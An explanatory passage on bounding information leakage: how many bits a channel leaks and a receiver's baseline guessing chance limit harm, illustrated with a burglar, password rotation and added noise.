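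A burglar knows that one of 1,024 houses contains a painting, but has time to enter only one. Without more information, the burglar has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A one-bit message from an accomplice raises this to at most 1 in 512, however the accomplice chooses the message. If there are only two houses, one bit is enough to guarantee that the burglar finds the painting.

Whether a small leak can cause great harm depends on how much the receiver could achieve by guessing without it. Suppose a uniformly random 64-bit password protects $1 billion and the system allows one attempt. The expected loss from a blind guess is far less than a cent, and after a leak of 30 bits it is still at most about 6 cents. The same number of bits could reveal the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about a person's health.

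The person protecting the secret can reduce either factor, N or G₀. If a channel leaks at most 1 bit a day, a 64-bit password that lasts 30 days leaks at most 30 bits before an independent one replaces it. The chance of guessing it in one attempt is then at most 1 in 17 billion. If the password stays the same, the limit becomes useless after 64 days.

A fact such as a diagnosis cannot be replaced, and a yes-or-no secret cannot be made longer, but adding noise can still help protect them. If a one-bit output flips 40% of the time whatever its value, the factor is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so an observer who starts with an even chance of guessing the secret can raise that chance to at most 60%. Repeated outputs with independent noise weaken this protection. After four outputs, the factor is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and the theorem no longer rules out certainty.

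A limit on messages cannot reduce G₀. If the burglar has time to search all 1,024 houses, he will get the painting even if the accomplice sends nothing, so the owner needs better locks.
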